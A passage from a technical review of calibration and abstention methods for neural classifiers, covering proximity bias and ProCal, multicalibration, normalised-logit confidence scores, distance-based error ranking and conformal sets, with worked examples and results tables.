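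*Simple Calibration via Geodesic Kernels* (Dey, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead defines the distance between two inputs by comparing which of the network's units they switch on. Many networks consist of units that are either on or off for a given input. Inputs that switch on the same units lie in the same region, within which the network computes a linear function. A path consists of one unit from each of the final layers, and the method calculates the share of all possible paths on which the two inputs have the same on-off pattern. The geodesic distance is 1 minus this share. If two inputs agree on 80% of the units in one layer and 90% in the next, they agree on 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the paths, so their distance is 0.28.

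For a new input, the method finds the nearest region that contains training examples and places a bell-shaped curve over its centre. The height of the curve at the new input, multiplied by how common each class is in and around that region, gives a score for each class. A small constant added to every score dominates far from the training data, where the curve is almost zero, so the probabilities there approach the overall class frequencies (0.1 each for ten equally common classes). DAC doesn't guarantee this, because its normalised distances can't exceed 2, which limits its temperature, while the logits of an extreme input can be arbitrarily large.

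Dey and colleagues tested the method on vision transformers. On CIFAR-100, it reduced the ECE from 0.10 to 0.02 but also reduced accuracy from 86.72% to 85.46%. Platt scaling reached the same ECE with an accuracy of 86.61%, so using distance brought no benefit on familiar inputs. The benefit was large on unfamiliar inputs such as photographs of house numbers, where the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was about 0.97 before correction, 0.79 with Platt scaling and 0.11 with geodesic kernels. The benefit was smaller for the CIFAR-100 network on CIFAR-10 images, where average confidence fell from about 0.24 to 0.13.

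A user who needs the original predictions can again keep the network's predicted class and report the probability that KCal or the geodesic method assigns to it. If the network predicts cat but the kernel estimate strongly favours dog, the user would see "cat" with a probability of perhaps 0.1, a much clearer warning than the 0.448 that DAC gave the distant photograph.

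## Miscalibration that differs between common and unusual inputs

Suppose a classifier gives every prediction a confidence of 0.7. Half of its inputs are common, and it classifies 90% of those correctly. The other half are unusual, and it classifies 50% of those correctly. Its overall accuracy is 70%, so its ECE is zero, even though its confidence is 0.2 too low on common inputs and 0.2 too high on unusual ones.

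Xiong, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks*, use this example to show what averaging over all inputs can hide. They worry most about people from groups that are rare in the training data. For instance, a network might be 98% confident that a patient with dark skin does not have skin cancer when the patient's risk is 40%. Correcting the miscalibration in the example requires information besides the confidence, such as distance, to tell the two halves apart.

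### Proximity and PIECE

Xiong and colleagues turn the kNN distance into a number between 0 and 1, which they call proximity:

D(x) = exp(−average distance from x's embedding to its 10 nearest neighbours).

Proximity is computed from an input's average distance to its neighbours in held-out data, not in the training set. An average distance of 0.22 gives a proximity of 0.80, and one of 1.61 gives 0.20. A classifier has proximity bias if predictions with the same confidence but different proximity have different accuracy.

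To measure the resulting error, the team modified the ECE. The proximity-informed expected calibration error, or PIECE, is

PIECE = average over p and d of |P(correct given confidence p and proximity d) − p|.

In the example, PIECE is 0.2. PIECE and ECE differ only in when they take absolute values. At each confidence, ECE averages the gaps over all proximities before taking the absolute value, so −0.2 and +0.2 cancel. PIECE takes the absolute value of each gap before averaging. An average of absolute values is at least as large as the absolute value of the average, so PIECE is never lower than ECE. The two are equal if, at each confidence, the gaps at all proximities have the same sign.

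The paper estimates PIECE by sorting the test predictions into 15 bins by confidence and splitting each bin into 10 by proximity. With 150 bins, chance alone produces large gaps between confidence and accuracy, so a measured PIECE above the ECE doesn't prove that a classifier has proximity bias.

### A test on 504 networks

Xiong's team therefore tested for the bias on 504 public networks trained on ImageNet. They sorted the validation photographs into five equal groups by proximity and kept the highest and lowest. For 10,000 photographs from the high group, they looked for photographs in the low group with nearly the same confidence, then did the same in reverse. They discarded pairs whose confidences differed by more than 0.05. Any large difference in accuracy between the matched sets must therefore come from something other than confidence.

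Accuracy differed significantly between the two sets for over 80% of the networks, and for 72% after a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold when there are many tests. These shares may be somewhat too high. Each group holds at most 10,000 of the 50,000 validation photographs, so the matched sets almost certainly contain some photographs several times, and in an ordinary significance test each repeat counts as new evidence.

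More accurate networks tended to have a larger bias. Among the accurate ones, transformers had a larger bias than convolutional networks. Temperature scaling, ensemble temperature scaling and a multi-class form of isotonic regression all left the bias about as large as before.

Overfitting is a plausible cause. Accuracy on low-proximity photographs was 31.7 percentage points higher for training images than for validation images, compared with 0.6 points for high-proximity photographs. The networks were less confident on unusual photographs, but their confidence fell less than their accuracy did.

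### ProCal

The team's remedy, ProCal, estimates the chance that a prediction is correct from its confidence and its proximity. It has two forms. The first, density-ratio calibration, uses Bayes' rule:

P(correct given p and d) = f_right(p, d) / (f_right(p, d) + f_wrong(p, d) × n_wrong/n_right).

Here f_right is the density of confidence and proximity among the correct calibration predictions, f_wrong is the density among the wrong ones, and n_right and n_wrong are the numbers of correct and wrong predictions. Suppose the classifier from the opening example has 1,000 calibration inputs. It is right on 450 of the 500 common ones and 250 of the 500 unusual ones. Unusual inputs make up 250/700, or 0.357, of the correct predictions and 250/300, or 0.833, of the wrong ones. The formula gives 0.357 / (0.357 + 0.833 × 300/700) = 0.5, which is the true accuracy on unusual inputs.

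With real data, ProCal estimates the densities with kernels, which is feasible because there are only two dimensions. One weakness is that the exponential gives large distances nearly the same proximity. Average distances of 10 and 20 both give a proximity below 0.0001, so they are hardly distinguishable in a kernel estimate.

The second form, Bin-Mean-Shift, sorts the calibration examples into two-dimensional bins by confidence and proximity. It then moves each confidence part of the way towards the accuracy of its bin:

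new confidence = p + λ × (accuracy of the bin − average confidence of the bin).

With the default λ of 0.5, the confidence in the example becomes 0.6 for unusual inputs and 0.8 for common ones. This halves each gap, which reduces its contribution to the Brier score from 0.2² = 0.04 to 0.1² = 0.01. Unlike histogram binning, the shift keeps the differences in confidence within a bin. It can also push a confidence above 1, so an implementation should clip the result.

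### What ProCal improved

iNaturalist 2021 is a collection of photographs of plants and animals that includes many rare species. Xiong and colleagues fitted each correction on 50,000 of its images and tested it on another 50,000, with and without ProCal as a second step:

| First step | ECE | ECE with ProCal | PIECE | PIECE with ProCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0485 | 0.0078 | 0.0491 | 0.0151 |
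| Temperature scaling | 0.0203 | 0.0070 | 0.0234 | 0.0143 |
| Ensemble temperature scaling | 0.0112 | 0.0066 | 0.0179 | 0.0138 |
| Multi-class isotonic regression | 0.0105 | 0.0098 | 0.0163 | 0.0164 |

Most of the improvement in the first row does not require distance, since isotonic regression alone reduced PIECE to 0.0163. The remaining values are also close to what chance would produce, and the lowest PIECE values in the table could be entirely noise. Each of the 150 bins holds about 333 test predictions, so even a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an average gap of about 0.013 in bins with 90% accuracy and 0.022 in bins with 50%.

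A test on sketches gives better evidence that distance helped. The team fitted the corrections for a large vision transformer on ImageNet photographs and tested them on 50,000 sketches of the same classes. Temperature scaling raised the ECE from 0.039 to 0.076, and adding ProCal lowered it to 0.024. Across six starting points, PIECE ranged from 0.039 to 0.080 without ProCal and from 0.026 to 0.033 with it.

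ProCal was less reliable after corrections that use bins or steps. In these four cases it raised the ECE:

| Test data | First step | ECE | ECE with ProCal | PIECE | PIECE with ProCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions sorted by topic (Yahoo) | Isotonic regression | 0.0064 | 0.0084 | 0.0208 | 0.0175 |
| Sentence pairs from new sources (MultiNLI) | Isotonic regression | 0.0088 | 0.0143 | 0.0246 | 0.0261 |
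| ImageNet, vision transformer | Histogram binning | 0.0469 | 0.0688 | 0.0732 | 0.0776 |
| Sketches | Multi-class isotonic regression | 0.0028 | 0.0122 | 0.0424 | 0.0273 |

In the last row, isotonic regression had an almost perfect ECE on the sketches only because large errors in opposite directions cancelled. ProCal reduced those errors, so this result is not really a failure. In the second and third rows both measures got worse, probably because the second round of binning added noise to an already noisy correction. The team reports no Brier score or log loss for any of these tests, so it is hard to say how much the probabilities improved overall.

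Both methods add little processing time. On a vision transformer that takes 5.60 milliseconds per image, Bin-Mean-Shift added 0.10 milliseconds and the density form added 0.69 milliseconds.

### Rebuilding the other probabilities

ProCal changes only the confidence of the predicted class, so the prediction stays the same. However, the probabilities no longer sum to one, and anyone who needs the full probability vector has to rebuild it.

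Rescaling the other classes to fit the new confidence can change the predicted class. Suppose the probabilities of cat, dog and horse are (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). If ProCal lowers the confidence to 0.5, rescaling gives (0.5, 0.366, 0.134), but if it lowers the confidence to 0.4, rescaling gives (0.4, 0.439, 0.161), and dog overtakes cat. It is safer to use the temperature at which the largest probability equals the new confidence. For 0.4, this gives (0.4, 0.329, 0.271), which keeps the original order. The largest of three probabilities can't be below 1/3, so the software has to report any confidence below that as a separate score. With either method, the probabilities of dog and horse come from a formula and may be badly calibrated.

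### Grouping loss and multicalibration

Proximity bias is one source of grouping loss. For the top-class Brier score, grouping loss is the variance in the chance of a correct prediction among inputs with the same confidence. In the opening example it is 0.2², or 0.04. Nobody knows the true chance for a single photograph, so *Beyond calibration* estimates a lower bound on the loss. A decision tree splits the embeddings of inputs with similar confidence into regions, and the variance in accuracy between regions is the part of the loss that the split captures. The tree can use any direction in the embedding space, so it can detect differences that a single distance misses.

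With this method, the paper found substantial grouping loss in most of 15 vision networks on paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet classes, even after isotonic recalibration. It found little or none on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Xiong's team found proximity bias on ordinary photographs in most networks, but both results can be true because a significance test on thousands of photographs can detect an accuracy gap too small to produce much grouping loss. If two equal groups differ in accuracy by four percentage points, each is two points from the average, so the grouping loss is only 0.02², or 0.0004. Together, the results suggest that accounting for distance helps little on familiar photographs and more under distribution shift.

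Multicalibration, an idea from *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), requires calibration within every group in a large collection. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) gives the example of a hospital's risk score, which might be too high for older patients and too low for those from one clinic. Correcting each group separately fails when groups overlap, because an older patient from that clinic would need two different corrections. ProCal avoids this because its proximity groups don't overlap, but it treats all unusual inputs alike. If a network is overconfident on rare species and underconfident on blurred photographs, and both have low proximity, their errors can still cancel.

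Models often need no special correction to be multicalibrated. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, found that models with good overall calibration tend to be fairly well calibrated within groups too, and that ordinary calibration methods are sometimes enough. They ran 40,000 experiments on eight datasets, and also trained the uncorrected models on the examples that the others set aside for calibration. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) found more room for improvement. The uncorrected model had a higher multicalibration error than the corrected ones on every dataset except one, where its error was already low.

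### Lowering confidence on purpose

DAC, kNN-UE and ProCal are all designed to make confidence match accuracy. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues, 2025) instead deliberately makes doubtful predictions underconfident, so that a reviewer is more likely to check them.

The method identifies these predictions with conformal prediction, which gives each input a set of plausible classes. For a new input, it finds the 20 nearest neighbours in a separate labelled dataset and derives a cutoff from the probabilities the network gave to their true classes. If the network gave the true class at least 0.3 for nearly all the neighbours, the set of plausible classes contains every class with a probability of at least 0.3. For (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) that is only cat, which is also the predicted class, so the prediction counts as trustworthy. With harder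 neighbours and a cutoff of 0.2, the set would contain both cat and dog, and the prediction would count as doubtful.

Trusted predictions get ordinary isotonic regression, fitted separately for each class. For doubtful ones, the method fits isotonic regression to the targets

β × p + (1 − β)/K,

where p is the original probability, K is the number of classes and β is at most 1. These targets contain no labels. Since they rise with p, the regression simply reproduces them, and the "calibration" of doubtful predictions amounts to mixing in a uniform distribution. With β = 0.9 and three classes, a confidence of 0.665 becomes 0.632 however often such predictions are right.

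Gharoun's team tested the method on two pretrained networks, BiT and CoAtNet, and three versions of the CIFAR data. It had a lower ECE than no correction in every setting, but a higher one than isotonic regression applied to all predictions alike:

| Network and data | No correction | Plain isotonic regression | Two-group method |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, CIFAR-10 | 0.066 | 0.005 | 0.036 |
| BiT, CIFAR-100 in 20 broad classes | 0.097 | 0.020 | 0.065 |
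| BiT, CIFAR-100 | 0.160 | 0.039 | 0.099 |
| CoAtNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.028 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| CoAtNet, CIFAR-100 in 20 broad classes | 0.232 | 0.022 | 0.067 |
| CoAtNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.138 | 0.028 | 0.051 |

The Brier score was also worse than with plain isotonic regression in five of the six settings. The paper presents the loss of calibration as an intended trade-off for fewer confident mistakes. Accuracy shifted by up to 0.9 percentage points because class-by-class isotonic regression can change the predicted class, although the paper describes the predicted labels as unaltered.

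Between 57% and 67% of the doubtful predictions were correct, depending on the setting, so many of them did not warrant their lower confidence. For BiT on CIFAR-100, the method classed 73% of all predictions as doubtful.

The team called a prediction certain if its entropy, scaled to run from 0 to 1, was below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, BiT on the 20 broad classes made certain but wrong predictions on 10.9% of images with plain isotonic regression and 4.8% with the two-group method. But certain and correct predictions also fell, from 70.5% to 58.8%. Lowering the threshold also reduces certain but wrong predictions, so a fair comparison should allow plain isotonic regression a lower threshold.

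For BiT on CIFAR-100, plain isotonic regression with a threshold of 0.4 was certain and right on 53.5% of images and certain but wrong on 10.0%. The two-group method with a threshold of 0.5 had 53.2% and 11.1%, slightly worse on both. In the other settings, too, plain isotonic regression with a suitable threshold gives nearly the same trade-off between the two rates. The two-group method therefore mostly makes the classifier more cautious, which a user can also do by adjusting the threshold, without measuring distance or giving up calibration.

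### Groups with few calibration examples

Any correction that treats unusual inputs separately relies on unusual calibration examples, which are scarce. With 5,000 calibration examples and 150 bins, each bin holds about 33. If 70% of the predictions in a bin are right, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 0.08. Moving the confidence to the measured accuracy then lowers the expected Brier score only if the true gap between confidence and accuracy exceeds 0.08. Moving it halfway, as Bin-Mean-Shift does by default, lowers the expected score if the gap exceeds 0.046. With 333 examples per bin, these thresholds fall to 0.025 and 0.014.

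ProCal's results on ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet with many rare classes, fit this pattern. With a calibration set of 5,000 images, adding ProCal to temperature scaling lowered ECE from 0.0220 to 0.0185 but left PIECE at 0.038.

Measuring the problem takes less data than correcting it. For measurement, *Beyond calibration* recommends regions of only about a dozen examples. Chance differences between such small regions inflate the naive estimate of grouping loss, but the paper subtracts the expected inflation, and the remaining noise averages out over many regions. The noise does not average out in a correction, because each input receives the shift estimated for its own region.

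*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that reaching a multicalibration error of ε takes about ε⁻³ examples if the number of groups grows as ε shrinks, compared with ε⁻² for ordinary calibration. Halving the error then takes eight times as many examples instead of four. With a fixed number of groups, the rate is the same as for ordinary calibration, which favours a few broad proximity groups over many narrow ones. Separately, Okoroafor proves that, for some collections of groups, computing an existing predictor's multicalibration error is harder than training a multicalibrated predictor.

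Weak labels, which are cheaper than ordinary ones but carry less information, may help. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) uses them to estimate multicalibration error. In a simulation where the researchers knew how the weak labels were generated, the estimation error shrank in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of labels halved it.

If a kind of input is missing from the calibration set, Bin-Mean-Shift puts it in the lowest-proximity bin and applies the shift it learned from the least common calibration examples, no matter how much farther away the input is. DAC would instead keep raising the temperature as distance increases.

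## Ranking the classifier's own mistakes and abstaining

An abstaining classifier answers only when its confidence score exceeds a threshold and leaves the other inputs to a person. Abstaining changes only which predictions people accept without checking, not the predicted classes, so the score has to rank correct predictions above wrong ones.

### What abstention gains

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 photographs and gets 800 right. With a confidence threshold of 0.7, it answers 600 of them, 570 correctly. Coverage falls from 100% to 60%, and accuracy on the answered photographs rises from 80% to 95%. A person labels the other 400, catching 170 of the classifier's 200 mistakes but also checking 230 photographs it had labeled correctly.

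With a perfect ranking, all 600 answers would have been right. Rabanser and Papernot call the difference in accuracy, here 5 percentage points, the selective-classification gap. Its average over all coverages is the E-AURC.

No score can be expected to close this gap completely. If the classifier has an 80% chance of being right on each of 100 blurred photographs, nothing in the photographs separates the 80 or so right predictions from the wrong ones. Rabanser and Papernot therefore single out the ranking error, the part of the gap that a better score can remove. It is the difference in accuracy between the inputs the classifier answers and the same number of inputs with the highest true chance of being right. If the best possible choice of 600 photographs gave 97% accuracy, the ranking error would be 2 points, and the other 3 points would remain whatever the score.

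The unavoidable part can be large. Rabanser and Papernot tested a small language model, Gemma 3 4B, on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. The E-AURC of its confidence was 0.107 on all questions, 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. Ranking answers at random gives an E-AURC between 0.31 and 0.37 when 40% to 80% of them are wrong, so the model's confidence probably ranked its answers to the noisiest questions little better than chance.

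The threshold also has some error because users choose it using a limited number of examples. With 1,000 examples and a planned coverage of 60%, the coverage on new inputs has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

### Why better calibration need not help

Suppose the classifier above is overconfident, and a correction lowers all its confidences without changing their order, turning 0.9 into 0.8 and 0.7 into 0.6. If it answers only for the 600 photographs with the highest confidences, it will still answer for the same 600 and make the same 30 mistakes. If it instead keeps a threshold of 0.7, it will answer for fewer photographs and make fewer mistakes, but raising the threshold on the original confidences would have the same effect.

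This holds for any strictly increasing function of the confidence. Binning doesn't qualify, because it gives many inputs the same confidence. If 200 photographs tie at the threshold and the reviewer has time for only 100, the software has to pick the 100 at random. For this reason, Rabanser and Papernot advise against using binning for abstention.

Temperature scaling is a subtler case, because with more than two classes it can change the order of the inputs. If r_j is the probability of a rival class j divided by that of the predicted class, the confidence at temperature T is

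confidence = 1 / (1 + Σ r_j^(1/T)).

Suppose a classifier with ten classes labels two photographs. For photograph A, it gives the predicted class a probability of 0.75 and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine classes. For photograph B, it gives the predicted class 0.73 and nearly all the rest to one other class.

| | Photograph A | Photograph B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each serious rival | 0.25/9 = 0.028 | 0.27 |
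| Ratio r | 0.028/0.75 = 1/27 | 0.27/0.73 = 0.37 |
| Sum at T = 1 | 9 × 1/27 = 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Confidence at T = 1 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Sum at T = 2 | 9 × 1/√27 = 1.73 | √0.37 = 0.61 |
| Confidence at T = 2 | 0.37 | 0.62 |

A higher temperature raises the probability of each low-scoring class, and input A has nine such classes. At T = 2, a classifier with a confidence threshold of 0.5 would answer on input B and abstain on input A.

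A single crossing between temperatures 1 and T is enough to swap two inputs. A and B have equal confidence only at a temperature of about 1.05, but B stays ahead at every temperature above it. Rabanser and Papernot therefore give a weak argument that such swaps are rare, namely that two inputs have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. How often swaps happen, and whether they put more mistakes at the bottom, depends on the network.

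### Training for calibration can worsen the ranking

Zhu and colleagues tested five training methods that other researchers had proposed or used to improve calibration:

- Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels.
- Label smoothing lowers the target for the true class slightly below 1 and spreads the remainder over the other classes.
- Focal loss gives less weight to examples the network already classifies well.
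- CS-KD penalises differences between the predictions for two examples of the same class.
- The L1 method penalises large logits.

Some of these clearly improved calibration. On CIFAR-10, focal loss lowered the ECE of a 110-layer ResNet from 0.041 to 0.016, and mixup lowered it to 0.030. But the AUROC for telling right predictions from wrong ones fell in every case below:

| Training | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | ResNet, CIFAR-100 | DenseNet, CIFAR-100 |
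|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.908 | 0.929 | 0.850 | 0.865 |
| Mixup | 0.869 | 0.912 | 0.840 | 0.863 |
| Label smoothing | 0.819 | 0.845 | 0.829 | 0.853 |
| Focal loss | 0.907 | 0.923 | 0.842 | 0.856 |
| CS-KD | 0.859 | 0.880 | 0.840 | 0.862 |
| L1 | 0.872 | 0.914 | 0.827 | 0.855 |

Label smoothing harmed the ranking most. On the first network, it raised the share of pairs in which a wrong prediction outranked a right one from 9% to 18%. The differences for focal loss on CIFAR-10 were no larger than the variation between training runs. Zhu's team found similar harm on ImageNet with an 18-layer ResNet.

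Label smoothing and mixup reduced average confidence mainly by lowering the network's confidence in its correct predictions, so the confidences of correct and incorrect predictions overlapped more.

The harm also depends on the threshold. On all four CIFAR-10 networks in the study, mixup lowered the AUROC but slightly improved the FPR95, which is measured at a very permissive threshold. A user who wants the classifier to answer nearly every input might therefore prefer the mixup network, but one who automates only the most confident cases would not.

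These methods require training, so someone with fixed weights cannot apply them. But many people download networks trained with mixup or label smoothing, and those networks already have the damaged ranking.

### Temperature scaling and the remaining gap

Zhu's team tested temperature scaling separately. When they fitted the temperature on held-out examples in the usual way, the ranking got slightly worse. Even when they chose the best temperature for ranking on the test set itself, which gives temperature scaling an unfair advantage, the improvement was negligible.

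Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (August 2025), reports much the same result on CIFAR-100. It compares plain confidence and temperature scaling with two methods that change the ranking more freely. Self-adaptive training gradually relabels uncertain training examples, and an ensemble averages five separately trained networks.

| | Small network: gap | ECE | ResNet-18: gap | ECE | WideResNet-50: gap | ECE |
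|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 0.086 | 0.142 | 0.033 | 0.052 | 0.031 | 0.066 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 | 0.008 | 0.033 | 0.045 | 0.032 | 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 | 0.116 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.046 |
| Ensemble | 0.065 | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.030 |

The contrast is clearest on the small network, where temperature scaling removed almost all of the calibration error but left the gap unchanged. On the two larger networks, it hardly improved calibration either, which is unusual for CIFAR-100 and may mean the fit was poor. Those results are therefore weaker evidence of what a well-fitted temperature can do.

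The ensemble's advantage may come partly from making fewer mistakes, as ensembles usually do compared with one network, because the average gap depends partly on the number of mistakes. The ensemble and self-adaptive training can also change the predicted class, so neither can be used directly when the original predictions must be kept.

Rabanser describes another way to re-rank predictions without new training, provided the developer saved checkpoints of the network during training. If these checkpoints disagree about an input's class, the final prediction is less trustworthy. The resulting score doesn't change the predicted class. Using it instead of plain confidence reduced the average gap from 0.019 to 0.009 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.008 to 0.003 on photographs of house numbers. On traffic signs, where plain confidence was almost perfect, the gap rose from 0.001 to 0.011.

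Changing the ranking can make it worse. The thesis lists vector scaling among the methods that can close the gap because it lets confidences change order. Two months later, Rabanser and Papernot advised against it, citing tests in which it consistently lowered the AUROC.

### A stronger score from the logits

Some accurate networks rank their own mistakes very badly, and for these a better use of the logits helps a great deal. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, tested more than 20 scores on 84 networks trained on ImageNet. The best was the normalised logit:

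score = (z_max − μ) / ‖z − μ‖_p.

Here z_max is the highest logit, μ is the average logit, and the denominator is the p-norm, found by raising the absolute value of each centred logit to the power p, adding the results, and taking the p-th root. Users choose p by trying several values on labelled examples and keeping the one with the lowest AURC. They can also compute the score from probabilities alone, because subtracting the average removes the constant that softmax discards.

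The score measures how far the predicted class stands out and does not depend on the overall size of the logits. For logits of (4, 2, 0), the centred values are (2, 0, −2), and with p = 2 the score is 2/2.83 = 0.71. For (2, 0, 0), the centred values are (1.33, −0.67, −0.67) and the score is 1.33/1.63 = 0.82. Softmax ranks the two inputs in the opposite order, with confidences of 0.87 and 0.79.

Cattelan and Silva used 5,000 images to tune each score and 45,000 to test it. They rescaled the AURC so that a perfect order scores 0 and a random one scores 1. The table shows a network with an unusually poor confidence, EfficientNet-V2-XL, and an older one, VGG16, whose confidence already worked well:

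| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| Confidence, temperature fitted for calibration | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| Confidence, temperature chosen for ranking | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Difference between the two highest logits | 0.194 | 0.205 |
| Highest logit | 0.768 | 0.338 |
| Highest normalised logit | 0.169 | 0.202 |

When plain confidence was used to decide which images to answer, EfficientNet-V2-XL had an error rate of at least 5% at every coverage, so no threshold could bring it down to 2%. With the normalised logit, the model reached a 2% error rate while answering 55.3% of the images.

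The normalised logit was noticeably better than plain confidence for 58 of the 84 networks. For the other 26, including VGG16, no score was clearly better than plain confidence. A user can compare the scores on the tuning images and keep plain confidence if nothing beats it. Fewer than 500 labelled images were enough to choose p almost as well as possible.

These results seem to contradict Zhu and Rabanser, since a well-chosen temperature halved the score of EfficientNet-V2-XL. The likely explanation is underconfidence. Cattelan and Silva found that the networks with the most room for improvement were rarely very confident. Such a network may give too much probability to hundreds of unlikely classes, and these small probabilities affect the ranking. A low temperature or a large p reduces their influence. Cattelan and Silva suspect that label smoothing and mixup cause the underconfidence,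 which fits the harm that Zhu's team measured. The networks that Zhu's team and Rabanser used were trained in the ordinary way, so they probably had little underconfidence to correct.

The temperature that gives the best ranking differs from the one that gives the best probabilities. On EfficientNet-V2-XL, the temperature fitted for calibration improved ranking only about a third as much as the one chosen for ranking. Turning normalised logits into softmax probabilities didn't reliably improve calibration and sometimes harmed it.

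A user can rank predictions by the normalised logit and still get a probability for each one by fitting an increasing function, such as Platt scaling, from that score to the chance that the prediction is right. Because the function is increasing, the ranking stays the same.

The improvement held when the inputs changed. A ResNet-50 classified 80.8% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 58.9% at the second of five levels of corruption. It could get back to 80.8% accuracy by classifying only the 52.3% of corrupted images ranked highest by plain confidence, or the 58.6% ranked highest by the normalised logit. A perfect ranking would have allowed 73%. In practice, setting the right threshold for these images would require labels for some of them.

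### What calibration still contributes to abstention

Calibrated confidences make it easier to choose a threshold for abstaining, because the average confidence on the inputs the classifier answers estimates its accuracy on them. For example, a hospital can predict the error rate if the classifier answers 60% of this month's scans, before it has labels for them. This works only while the scans resemble the calibration set.

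Measuring calibration can also expose misuse of abstention. Rabanser shows that an institution could train a network to be artificially unsure about people it would rather not serve, while the network's overall accuracy stays high. A bank could then refuse these people an automatic answer and give the uncertainty as the reason. An auditor could detect this by measuring calibration on labelled cases, because the network would be right about these people far more often than its confidence implied. The audit fails if the labelled cases include too few people from the affected group.

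### Does distance improve the ranking?

The normalised logit needs no hidden layers or datastore, so distance has to perform better to be worth using. There is some evidence that embeddings hold additional information about mistakes. Rabanser and Papernot trained a ResNet-18 on 80% of the training images and used the rest to train a small second network, which estimates from the embedding whether the ResNet is wrong. On CIFAR-10, the second network's advantage over the ResNet's own confidence hardly grew during training. On CIFAR-100 and a dataset of car models, it grew considerably, and temperature scaling did not prevent this. However, they measured the advantage by squared error, which also rewards better calibration, so part of it may not come from better ranking.

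Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tested distance directly. They note that a small change to an embedding affects the confidence only if it has a component in one particular direction. A vision transformer with 768-number embeddings therefore has 767 directions in which small changes have almost no effect on the confidence. The same is true of any single number, including a distance, so their observation shows only that a second score could add information.

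Their method, Canary, works as follows:

1. Take the embeddings of the training images that the network classifies correctly, and find the 512 directions in which they vary most.
2. Remove these directions from every embedding. What remains is the residual.
3. For a new input, measure the distance from its residual to the 100th nearest training residual of the predicted class.
4. Compare the distance and the confidence with those of correctly classified calibration examples. Let s_d be the share of these examples with a larger distance, and s_c the share with no higher confidence.
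5. Compute the score w × ln s_c + (1 − w) × ln s_d, with a weight w tuned on ordinary validation images.

Suppose w is 0.8. One photograph has s_c = 0.3 and s_d = 0.02, so its confidence is fairly normal, but almost no correct example lies as far out. Its score is 0.8 × (−1.20) + 0.2 × (−3.91) = −1.75. A second photograph has a lower confidence, with s_c = 0.2, but an ordinary distance, with s_d = 0.5. It ranks higher than the first, with a score of −1.43. An implementation needs a small floor for s_d, because its logarithm is minus infinity for an input farther out than every calibration example.

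Shin and Kim remove the main directions because these mostly separate the classes, which the confidence already reflects. Their experiments support this. Measuring distance to the predicted class instead of to the whole training set raised the AUROC of the distance alone by 5.6 percentage points. Combining the distance with confidence shrank this advantage to about 0.2 points. The choice still mattered on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs, where distance to the whole training set made the vision transformer's ranking worse.

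The experiments tested each of five networks on 77 kinds of shifted input: 75 combinations of corruption and severity, ImageNet-A, and a set of paintings, toys and other renditions. The table gives the average AUROC for three networks. SIRC also combines confidence with a residual, but it uses only the residual's length and ignores the predicted class.

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
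|---|---|---|---|
| kNN distance alone | 0.4939 | 0.5251 | 0.6837 |
| Trust Score | 0.8262 | 0.8357 | 0.8073 |
| SIRC with residual | 0.8471 | 0.8533 | 0.8317 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.8537 | 0.8531 | 0.8318 |
| Canary | 0.8545 | 0.8576 | 0.8406 |

Distance alone was no better than chance on the vision transformer. Canary matched or beat confidence by E-AURC in 382 of the 385 tests, and its three losses were no larger than the variation between runs. Most of the tests use the same photographs with different corruptions, so they are not fully independent.

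The gains are reliable but small. By AUGRC, Canary reduced unreviewed mistakes on EfficientNet-B4 from about 155 to 153 per 1,000 inputs, averaged over thresholds. On the vision transformer, the reduction was 0.2 per 1,000. Gains were larger on natural shifts than on artificial corruptions, and larger where confidence already ranked errors poorly. For example, of two versions of the same vision transformer that differed only in their final training, the one whose confidence ranked errors better gained 0.08 points of AUROC and the other gained 0.42.

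This pattern makes it unclear how much of the gain requires distance. Cattelan and Silva, using only logits, also found the largest gains on networks with poor confidence estimates. Shin and Kim's main comparison includes 19 other scores but not the normalised logit. It includes the highest logit without normalisation, which did badly in both studies. A fair test would compare the normalised logit with and without distance.

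The fDBD score also uses the embedding, measuring how close it lies to the boundaries between classes. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, fDBD reached an AUROC of 0.801, compared with 0.796 for Canary and 0.792 for confidence. On the ImageNet networks, its AUROC was up to 0.066 lower than that of confidence.

Canary adds little overhead, storing about 0.6 GB of residuals for ImageNet and scoring an image in about 50 microseconds. But it cannot detect a misclassified input that looks like a typical member of the wrong class, because such an input is close to that class in every direction. Distance methods that also count neighbours' labels have a different weakness. In kNN-UE's tests on named entities, adding the labels improved calibration but worsened the ranking.

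### Returning several classes instead of none

A classifier that is unsure between cat and dog can return a set containing both. Conformal prediction, which Gharoun's team used to pick out doubtful predictions, builds these sets so that they contain the true class at a rate the user chooses in advance, for example 90%. In its simplest form, the method uses the probability the classifier gave to the true class of each calibration example. With 99 examples and a target of 90%, the cutoff is the 10th-lowest of these probabilities. For a new input, the set contains every class whose probability is at least the cutoff.

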